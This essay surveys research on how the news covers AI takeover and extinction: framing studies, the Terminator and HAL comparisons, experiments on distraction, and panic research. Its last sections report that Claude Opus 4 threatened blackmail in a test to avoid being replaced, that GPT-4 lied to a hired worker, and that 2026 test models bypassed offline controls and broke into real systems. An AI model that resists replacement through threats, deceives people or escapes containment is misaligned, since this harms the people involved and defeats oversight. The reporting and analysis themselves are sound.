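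Sanguinetti and Palomo criticized much reporting for presenting AI as a kind of alien, something that acts by itself and that nobody made. To measure this, they built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of a headline, such as whether AI performs the action, whether the verb is normally used for people, and whether the headline mentions a danger such as an uprising. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by about 11 percent overall. It fell by 7 percent in the five national newspapers but rose by 61 percent in the five regional ones.

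Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional papers which suddenly had to write about AI lacked the experience to do it calmly. Headlines did become more anxious by this measure at the three regional papers where the number of AI headlines grew fastest. But the regional group's 61 percent rise exaggerates the change. Four of the five papers rose by between 16 and 59 percent, and the group as a whole rose more than any of them, probably because the mix of papers changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish paper that had the calmest headlines of all, supplied roughly three quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT but only about a third afterwards, when the other papers were publishing more of them.

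The index is also an indirect guide to takeover stories. It counts question marks and pronouns, so "Will AI help you sleep?" could score higher than a sober headline about extinction.

### How often the news mentioned extinction

Nerlich took a more direct approach, searching a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that contained both "existential risk" and AI. The search found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked increase from about 2017. About 200 of them were in British newspapers, which is not many given that Roe and Perkins collected more than three times as many headlines about AI in five months. But the two counts can't show what share of AI coverage warned of existential risk. Nerlich's search misses articles that say AI might "wipe out humanity" without using the phrase, and includes articles that use it only to dismiss the idea.

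For *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), three researchers read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. They recorded whether each piece was mainly an argument about a risk, and whether that risk was short-term or long-term. Short-term risks were concrete problems such as biased face recognition, and long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

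| Who wrote it | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| People in industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| **All** | **11** | **31** | **32** |

The politicians' row adds up to 12, but the study gives their total as 14, and some other rows are also off by one or two. The general pattern is still clear. Only 11 of the 74 pieces (15 percent) were mainly about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of them, and none were by computer scientists. Discussion of both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT's release, but discussion of short-term risk grew much more.

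One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 pieces, including one that argued that scare stories about AI hide the real problems. The other researchers coded those two. A bigger problem is that opinion pieces show what a few dozen people chose to argue about, and a country's news reports could look quite different.

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, complained to Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 about "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 31,252 articles that American, British, Indian, Australian, Israeli and South African outlets had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out and summarize every harm the articles reported, then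 sort the harms into seven categories. The model's sorting agreed well with their own on 300 examples.

Two categories of harm were the most common in the 12,385 articles that reported any. In the United States, 37 percent of these articles dealt with economic, social and environmental harm, and 31 percent with people using AI maliciously, such as to deceive voters. In Britain, the figures were 37 and 38 percent.

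Takeover belongs mainly in a less prominent category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The extended version of *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) defines this category to include AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes and may seek power, but also systems that don't work very well. The category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles that reported a harm, and only Israel had a higher share, at 21 percent. Articles reporting harm made up about 40 percent of the whole collection, so the category appeared in roughly 8 percent of the collection at most. Takeover must account for less than that, unless GPT-4o put many takeover stories under another heading, such as people losing their autonomy to machines.

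Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on extinction and the loss of control over civilization. Roe and Perkins found a different pattern in Britain, but their study compared headlines, whereas Allaham and colleagues compared harms. The American examples are illustrations and don't show how many right-leaning articles were about extinction.

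Extinction still came up often enough in the news to need its own category in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of English-language news in 27 countries. The study's initial list of risks, taken from government and company policies, did not include the end of humanity or AI turning against human interests. The researchers added "existential risks" after reading 1,060 summaries of harms from the news.

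### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

One recent study seems to contradict the picture of an alarmed press. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present, and most discussed ordinary uses of AI and what was good or bad about them. Benefits dominated in 46 percent and drawbacks in 37 percent. The most common complaint, found in more than half of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned possible massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

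However, the study, published in 2026, covers 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, and the last of them appeared five months before ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues chose that period partly because some commentators had thought interest in AI was fading. The number of articles in these newspapers had indeed declined after peaking in 2019, but it rose sharply in 2023.

Newspapers that year mostly wrote about AI as a product with faults, and predictions that it might escape human control were a very minor part of the coverage. The LaMDA affair, whose first weeks fall within the period, was an exception. Blake Lemoine's claims reached the front pages, and a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

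Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whom the articles quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody or only people without a stake. Articles that quoted politicians or officials were mostly negative. If that was still true a year later, the growing role of political leaders that Ryazanov and colleagues found could explain part of the gloomier tone. The effect of quoting company heads is harder to predict, because by May 2023 some of them were also warning about extinction from AI.

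### Share and volume

The results are easier to reconcile once the studies stand next to each other.

| Study | What they counted | Period | Nearest category to takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Articles in three American dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Threat to humanity's existence | A few of 208 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Sentences from 18 free news sites | June 2022 to May 2023 | Vague threats from AI | About 30% of danger-related sentences after ChatGPT |
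| Roe and Perkins | British headlines | January to May 2023 | Impending danger, including to jobs | 37% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces | 2000 to October 2023 | Long-term risk | 15% |
| Allaham and colleagues | Articles reporting a harm, in six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Unsafe or faulty AI | About 20% in the United States |

Vicsek and colleagues looked at expensive newspapers in a quiet year, while Ryazanov and colleagues looked at free websites, several of which had hardly covered AI before ChatGPT. About 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the Ryazanov collection predate ChatGPT's release. Results can also depend on whether a study analyzes headlines or full articles. Editors write headlines to attract readers, so headlines can be more alarming than the articles under them, as with the BBC's 2012 "robot uprising" story. A 1,000-word article with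 one sentence about extinction might count as a danger article in one study and as a business article in another.

The studies may also have missed the most intense period of coverage. Roe and Perkins, Ryazanov and colleagues, and Sanguinetti and Palomo all stopped collecting data on 30 or 31 May 2023. The statement on extinction came out on 30 May, so their figures include almost none of the reporting on it.

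The other thing to keep apart is a topic's share of the coverage and its volume. Suppose that journalists write 100 articles about AI in one period and 1,000 in the next. These numbers are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share about takeover | 5% | 3% |
| Articles about takeover | 5 | 30 |

Judging by its share of AI coverage, journalists lost interest in takeover relative to other AI topics, but they published six times as many stories about it as before.

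Ryazanov and colleagues found that about 1.9 percent of their articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most things people can, both before and after ChatGPT's release. But the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. Sentences describing AI as thinking, knowing or speaking like a person fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent of the total, while their number rose from 190 to 1,011. The researchers point out that people who read only about AI would have seen this language less often after the release, while general news readers would have seen it far more often.

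Agenda-setting, in which heavy coverage makes an issue seem important, depends on the volume of coverage. A theme's share of the coverage is a better guide to how journalists chose to frame AI. Fast and Horvitz found that loss of control was a minority theme in the *New York Times* up to 2016, though a growing one. It seems to have remained a minority theme after 2022, in a much larger body of news.

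Neither number measures how many people read each article, so a study like these would count Kevin Roose's column about Bing as one article.

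## Whether takeover coverage misleads, distracts or causes panic

Takeover seems to have been a minor theme in the news even in 2023, but there was so much AI news that critics still had plenty to object to. They have accused journalists of misdescribing the danger by comparing it to films, distracting from harm that AI is already doing, and starting a panic. Critics who complain about Terminator pictures often take the risk of extinction very seriously, while those who complain about distraction usually think it remote or imaginary.

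### The dispute over the Terminator

On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether that kind of threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work on the subject by making it sound ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, complained in 2018 about journalists who illustrated every article with a picture of the Terminator. Such researchers, like Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, worry about a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal, which it could do without hatred, self-awareness or a metal body.

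In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) collected these remarks and argued that they confuse the public. According to skluug, the case for worry needs only two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. The Terminator films start from the same premises. The post led to a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good.

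In the films, Skynet attacks people because they could stop it, not because it hates them. This is very close to what Bostrom described. skluug suspects that critics are remembering *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

skluug grants that the films hardly show superintelligence. People and machines fight a roughly fair war, since there would be no film if people stood no chance. But in that case, the honest answer to Yglesias's question would be that the real danger is "worse than Terminator". Someone who denies the likeness and then describes a machine that kills everybody will leave listeners wondering what they have misunderstood.

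Yglesias agreed the following month in *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thinks the useful part of the films is Skynet starting the nuclear war, which happens offscreen and doesn't involve the android with the shotgun. He also thinks the films handle politics well. In *Terminator 2* the heroine tries to prevent the war by destroying one company's research, but somebody else would build the system because rival armies would still want it. Yglesias admits he only skimmed *Superintelligence*, and most people will never read it.

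In *Followup on Terminator*, skluug quotes the best objection, which came from the forum's readers. The films spend most of their running time on fights that people win against robots, so a viewer could easily conclude that androids are the danger and that we could avoid it by not building armed ones. In Entman's terms, the comparison defines the problem roughly correctly but suggests the wrong remedy. Another reader pointed out that engineers and policy officials, many of them already sceptical, might stop listening as soon as somebody mentioned the film.

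skluug called the robots the most glaring hole in the original post, and withdrew a charge that rejecting the comparison was "fundamentally dishonest". The blogger also accepted that the comparison fits only one kind of risk and would be absurd for, say, biased software. But one reader who often explained AI risk to newcomers had found that most of them easily set aside the time travel and the androids, and that the film made the danger feel real to them. Another suggested testing the comparison on audiences, which nobody in the discussion had done.

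skluug is right about Skynet's motives, and I. J. Good's or Bostrom's machine would be at least as dangerous. Newspaper readers, though, see the picture and not the script, and the *New York Times* misdescribed Musk's and Hawking's argument in 2015 by making it sound like the film.

A comparison can also accurately represent a mistaken argument. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) put the argument to two scientists. Geoffrey Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't behave like this. Someone fetching you a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them.

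Mitchell's example is persuasive partly because getting coffee is a small errand. People with larger aims, such as winning a war, do gather resources and resist removal. Mitchell also conceded that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". She and Hinton therefore disagree much more about whether machines will tend to protect themselves than about whether they could do great damage.

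### HAL as the closer match

Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, calls HAL in *2001* a more useful warning than Skynet because HAL never decides that people are the enemy. Its orders conflict, and the astronauts become obstacles to carrying them out. Rojas quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a catastrophe doesn't require evil intentions, only a highly capable machine and people who can't completely specify what they want.

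Rojas explains the problem using the example of a request to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver doesn't need to be told not to run anybody over, steal a faster car or cut through a playground. A machine would need to learn all of this, and no list of forbidden shortcuts could be complete. Rojas sees a real case of this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

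| | The danger researchers describe | Skynet | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it harms people | They are in the way of its goal | It sees them as a threat | They plan to disconnect it |
| What people did wrong | Gave it a goal that left something out | Gave it the missiles | Gave it conflicting orders (in the novel) |
| Whether it is self-aware | Makes no difference | Yes, in the second film | The film leaves this open |
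| How it attacks | Perhaps in ways nobody foresees | Missiles, then robots | Through the ship's own equipment |
| Whether people can win | Probably not, if it is far more capable | Yes, after a long war | Yes, one man disconnects it |

HAL has a clear advantage in the fourth row. It is working equipment that people rely on, so the comparison doesn't suggest that the danger comes from robot soldiers. But the second row depends on the novel and early drafts of the script. A newspaper reader who remembers only the film knows that a computer killed people to avoid disconnection, which is also Skynet's story.

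The novel's version may also be too reassuring, since people can easily avoid ordering a machine to lie. Russell's point is harder to act on, because even honest and careful people can leave something important out of an instruction.

### Yudkowsky on fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people's first response was to mention the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objects to treating fiction as evidence, and this would apply to HAL too, however well the makers of *2001* understood computers.

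A storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can say "I don't know" and assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a scene, unreadable as a story, in which a man enters an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. Bostrom has pointed out that storytellers also choose what is fun to watch, and hardly anybody would pay to see humanity suddenly die out without warning or a battle.

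The choice matters because a detailed scenario is very unlikely before there is any evidence for it. Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit claim, though the figure is only illustrative and nobody has calculated it. The starting odds are then one to 2¹⁰⁰, or about one to 10³⁰. With 98 bits of evidence, the odds rise to one to four, and two more bits make them even. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth considering. A journalist who opens an interview by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has raised the scenario without that evidence.

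Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film as something that once happened somewhere else, and ask whether it will happen again. He doesn't think they believe the film itself, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He caught himself making the same mistake when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, and he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware.

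This is good advice for anyone making a forecast, including sceptics. A danger is no less likely because a film has shown it, so "that's just *The Terminator*" is not an argument against it. The advice also doesn't contradict skluug, who uses the films to explain two premises, not to prove them. Yudkowsky also suggests that a two-hour film can wreak havoc on people's judgment, but this claim has weaker support. The studies of viewers mostly found that science fiction gives people images of AI but does little to change their opinions of it.

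### The case that extinction talk distracts and advertises

The critics mainly argue that AI is already harming people. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. These harms can be investigated and legislated against now. Hanna and Bender see extinction as a fantasy that companies use to divert regulators' attention. As an example, they cite promises AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

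Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's departure from Google by warning against "sci-fi" "dressed up as science". Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry. One said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because the stories are so vivid, but that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie there.

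*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, makes two further arguments. The first is that if governments believe AI will be all-powerful, they will race each other to have it, which brings investment to companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that if the danger lies in future machines, the people building them look like the natural experts on it, so company executives dominate the debate and the people AI harms today have little part in it.

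A stronger accusation is that these warnings are advertising, because saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In Harari's account, it hired a human through a website for odd jobs to solve the puzzle, and told him that it was visually impaired. One of the presenters called this terrifying.

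The transcripts show that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire somebody and had given it an account on the website, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded GPT-4 of its task when it lost track. OpenAI's published account left out these prompts and interventions, and Harari's version closely followed OpenAI's. The essayist speculates that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". Harari was wrong about the plan but had a point about the deception, because GPT-4 produced the lie about its eyesight without help.

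The accusation returned in autumn 2026, when several AI researchers and executives warned of extinction within a decade. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argue that such warnings help to sell the technology or attract investors. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Another article by Ball describes AI destroying humanity as a story that the industry has imposed. Companies may well have helped to revive the story, but Butler and Čapek told versions of it long before there was an AI industry.

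### What the warnings' defenders answer

A company can profit from a true warning, so the profit doesn't settle whether the danger is real. It is still a reason to check the company's account against other people's. Some of those people have nothing to sell, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely.

It also isn't clear that fear sells AI. IBM kept its distance from HAL and played down Deep Blue, presumably because it expected a frightening computer to be bad for business. Alarming talk might work better on investors than on customers, but the critics cited here give examples, not sales figures.

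*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, questions the sincerity of the executives who signed it. It argues that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. This is a fair test of anyone who thinks the danger is immediate, but the statement did not say that it was. An executive could also believe in the danger and keep building because they thought rivals would carry on regardless, whether or not that is a good excuse.

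*Nature and the machines* answers the journal's editors by comparing the consequences of being wrong either way. Taking extinction seriously wastes some time and money if it is impossible, but ignoring it could lead to everyone's death if it is possible. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean eight million expected deaths, far more than most present harms cause. The weakness of this reasoning is that nobody knows the chance, and a large enough catastrophe can make almost any invented probability look urgent. Critics and defenders disagree mainly about whether the arguments for the danger are good enough to justify estimating its probability at all.

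Many defenders of takeover coverage reject the choice between worrying about AI takeover and worrying about present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) wanted people to talk about present harms as well. But the claim that takeover coverage distracts people from present harms is about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

### Three experiments on distraction

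In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how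 much they would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, since a few out of many tests will look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
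|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If extinction talk distracted readers, the figures in the other rows should have been negative, but only one was. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. This result deserves some attention because it is what the critics would predict. But in the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran with more people, partly to check the earlier results, the difference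 was small and in the other direction.

In the first experiment, the extinction headlines even raised people's estimates of how much present harm AI could do. Perhaps a frightening article about one danger makes people warier of the technology in general. Participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

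The experiments offer less evidence on whether takeover coverage works as advertising for AI companies. People who read about extinction did come to see AI as more powerful, at least in its ability to do harm, which supports part of the critics' claim. But the experiments don't show that this impression brings companies customers, investors or gentler laws, as the critics also claim.

### Editors, funders and legislators

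Participants in an experiment read five headlines and answer straight away, so the results can't show what a year of alarming coverage does to someone. The control group had also lived through 2023, so the experiment compares a little more extinction talk with the usual amount rather than with none.

A more serious difficulty is that Hoes and Gilardi did not study governments or companies, which were the main concern of Nature's editors and of Hanna and Bender. People using a rating scale can give every danger a nine. But an editor has one front page, a foundation can spend each grant only once, and a parliamentary committee has time for only so many hearings, so attention to one problem can leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but leaves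 open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulation.

Extinction talk distracts institutions only if politicians are concentrating on future AI, that talk is the reason, and present harms receive less attention as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines similar steps and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems did not fall and in some cases grew alongside discussion of extinction. In Swedish opinion pages, discussion of short-term risks grew the most after ChatGPT's release. Biden's order of October 2023, which followed the pause letter and the extinction statement, still dealt with discrimination, privacy and faked content.

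This evidence has some value, but it doesn't rule out distraction, because attention to present harms might have grown even faster if the companies had never mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers could compare the hearings, grants or front pages of countries where extinction was a major topic in 2023 with those of similar countries where it was not. Until somebody does, both the critics' claim about institutions and the reply to it remain unproven.

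### Whether newspapers caused a panic about ChatGPT

A moral panic is public alarm, spread by the media, that is out of proportion to the threat. Sociologists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain sudden campaigns against particular groups or crimes, and later writers applied it to technologies such as the social network Myspace. In the standard account, concern grows quickly, people become hostile to whatever they blame, and most come to agree about the danger. Journalists usually get much of the blame for the panic, although researchers have seldom compared what newspapers printed with what their readers thought.

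In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at the University of Amsterdam. They collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch newspapers and news sites had published between January and October 2023. Over the same months, they put the same questions to a panel of Dutch adults four times. After quality checks, the first round had 1,212 respondents and the last had 750.

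A computer program classified each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so an article with three positive and five negative sentences out of ten would score −0.2.

The panel members had said how many days a week they usually read each newspaper or site. Dubèl and colleagues used this to estimate how much each person had seen:

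1. They counted the articles about ChatGPT that each outlet published in the four weeks before a survey.
2. They multiplied that count by the number of days a week the person read the outlet.
3. They added up the results for all the outlets and took the logarithm, so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate.

If a newspaper had run 10 such articles and a website had run 20, someone who read the newspaper five days a week and the website two days a week would have a total of (5 × 10) + (2 × 20), or 90. The natural logarithm of 90 is 4.5. To estimate the effect of tone, Dubèl and colleagues also multiplied each outlet's figure by its average tone score.

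| Survey round, 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Will make society worse (1) or better (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March and April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July and August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September and October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

The news helped people find out about ChatGPT. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the predicted share who would learn of it by the next round was 54 percent for people with fairly high exposure and 45 percent for people with fairly low exposure. But exposure to negative coverage did not make people more negative, and exposure to strongly worded coverage did not make them expect a larger effect on society. From the start to the end of the coverage, the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

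On average, people were slightly pessimistic all year, since 4 is the middle of the seven-point scale. Their answers dipped by about a quarter of a point in March and April, around the time of the pause letter, and had recovered by autumn. Warnings might have caused the dip, or it might reflect a change in who was answering, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT were asked and that group was growing. Either way, the dip was too small to call a panic.

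The Amsterdam study doesn't test takeover stories directly. A sentence in which Hinton warned about future machines would count only if it mentioned ChatGPT, and the program would then look for the attitude it expressed toward the chatbot. Dubèl and colleagues also estimated what people had read from their usual habits, so they can't tell who read a particular article. But the method was accurate enough to detect learning, so it would probably have detected a large effect on opinion too. Because no panic occurred, the data can't show whether newspapers would drive one.

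Counting how many people fear extinction can't by itself show whether they are panicking. Fear is panic only if it is greater than the danger justifies, and Hinton and his critics disagree about how great the danger is. Researchers can measure how fast fear spreads and whether newspapers spread it, but they can't call it a moral panic without taking a side in that disagreement.

Dubèl and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the calm. ChatGPT may threaten skilled workers more than the vulnerable groups that panics usually concern. Journalists and governments may also have learned to handle new technology better. The third possibility is that the panic had not happened yet. Earlier panics often began with fears for children, and few children were using chatbots in 2023.

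### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wanted the public to demand rules on AI, observed in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had produced no mass movement. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They wanted to know which warnings would move everybody else.

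A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This made people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call everything important.

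Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups in the sample. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked it better than most, it came fourth out of six themes.

A forced choice only ranks messages against each other, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. Participants also said which messages they found compelling, but nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Each theme had three messages, so a single badly worded one can lower the theme's score a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI that had been "a good therapist" until it made its user doubt what was real.

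The campaigners had concluded from an earlier survey that jobs and children were the most promising themes, and they presented the test as confirmation. But they also believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that warning about extinction works worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond weakly to dangers they have never experienced. They add that films have given audiences a picture of takeover that seems to belong with superhero villains rather than policy. Vicsek and Pinter had raised a similar possibility after their interviews in Budapest. The message test can't confirm any of these explanations, because it measured which messages people preferred, not why.

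Films about other dangers seem to have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues name *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that made the public take an issue more seriously. They attribute the difference to its viewers knowing about Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI takeover has no such precedent outside fiction.

The campaigners report other signs that the public was not panicking. In various polls, about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but only when asked about it. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment among the problems people thought important. Under a simple agenda-setting model, AI should have ranked higher after two and a half years of heavy coverage.

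Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on teenage suicides linked to chatbots. This fits what Dubèl and colleagues had said about children and earlier panics. These figures predate the incidents of 2026, when AI systems broke into real computers and people had real events to think of as well as films.

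## Real AI incidents, films and polls, 2024 to December 2026

The 2023 story about a drone killing its operator described a thought experiment. From 2025, reporters could also draw on AI companies' published accounts of their own models threatening people and breaking into computers. The models made the threats in an invented office scenario but broke into real organisations' systems, and some reporters later overlooked this difference.

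### The blackmail test, May 2025

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a system card, a technical report on how the model had behaved in tests. In one test, the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions and gave it access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that in most of these scenarios the model threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead.

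The testers had left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail. Anthropic wrote that the model generally preferred to preserve itself by ethical means when it could. In June the company tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer acted against their employer in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic's full account, *Agentic Misalignment*, stresses that the people and companies were fictional and that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

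Fortune explained how the testers had limited the model's choices. The programmer Willison, in his blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, called the blackmail one of the most entertaining details in the system card and was not surprised that it had attracted so much attention. But the conditions were easy to leave out when retelling the story. In September 2026 the Indian site South First mentioned reports that Claude "had tried to blackmail its way out of a shutdown", without saying that this happened in a test. It also dated the reports to the end of 2025, about half a year too late.

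The plot is very close to HAL's, though HAL learns of the threat by reading lips and Claude did so from emails. Three months after the system card came out, James Cameron said he was having trouble writing a new Terminator story. Slashdot quotes him as saying he didn't know what to write "that won't be overtaken by real events".

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models they were testing had gained access to real computer systems without permission. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

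Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) reports that researchers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. This explanation is less dramatic than the news coverage. But the models also came across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on, which is more worrying than what the news described. Anthropic judged this reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment.

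The Associated Press wrote that both companies' models had "broken out" of their testing environments. That describes OpenAI's models, which had bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline, better than Anthropic's. The website of the American broadcaster PBS ran one fair headline, "Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing". Another read "AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans". People had in fact given the models hacking tasks, but nobody had asked them to attack real organisations.

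*Forget Skynet* compared OpenAI's models to HAL. On 26 July the Associated Press published a film viewing guide, which ABC News carried as *AI might be watching you* (2026). It opens by saying that AI is taking over the world "in the metaphorical sense — for now, at least". It also quotes Cameron as having "recently" said "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen", but he said it in 2023.

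*WarGames* is probably the film in the guide closest to what happened at Anthropic. Its computer cannot tell a game from a war, and Anthropic's models had also treated real targets as part of an exercise. The guide gives first place to *The Terminator*, in which Skynet knows its targets are real, and introduces *WarGames* as proof that not all AIs in films are bad.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

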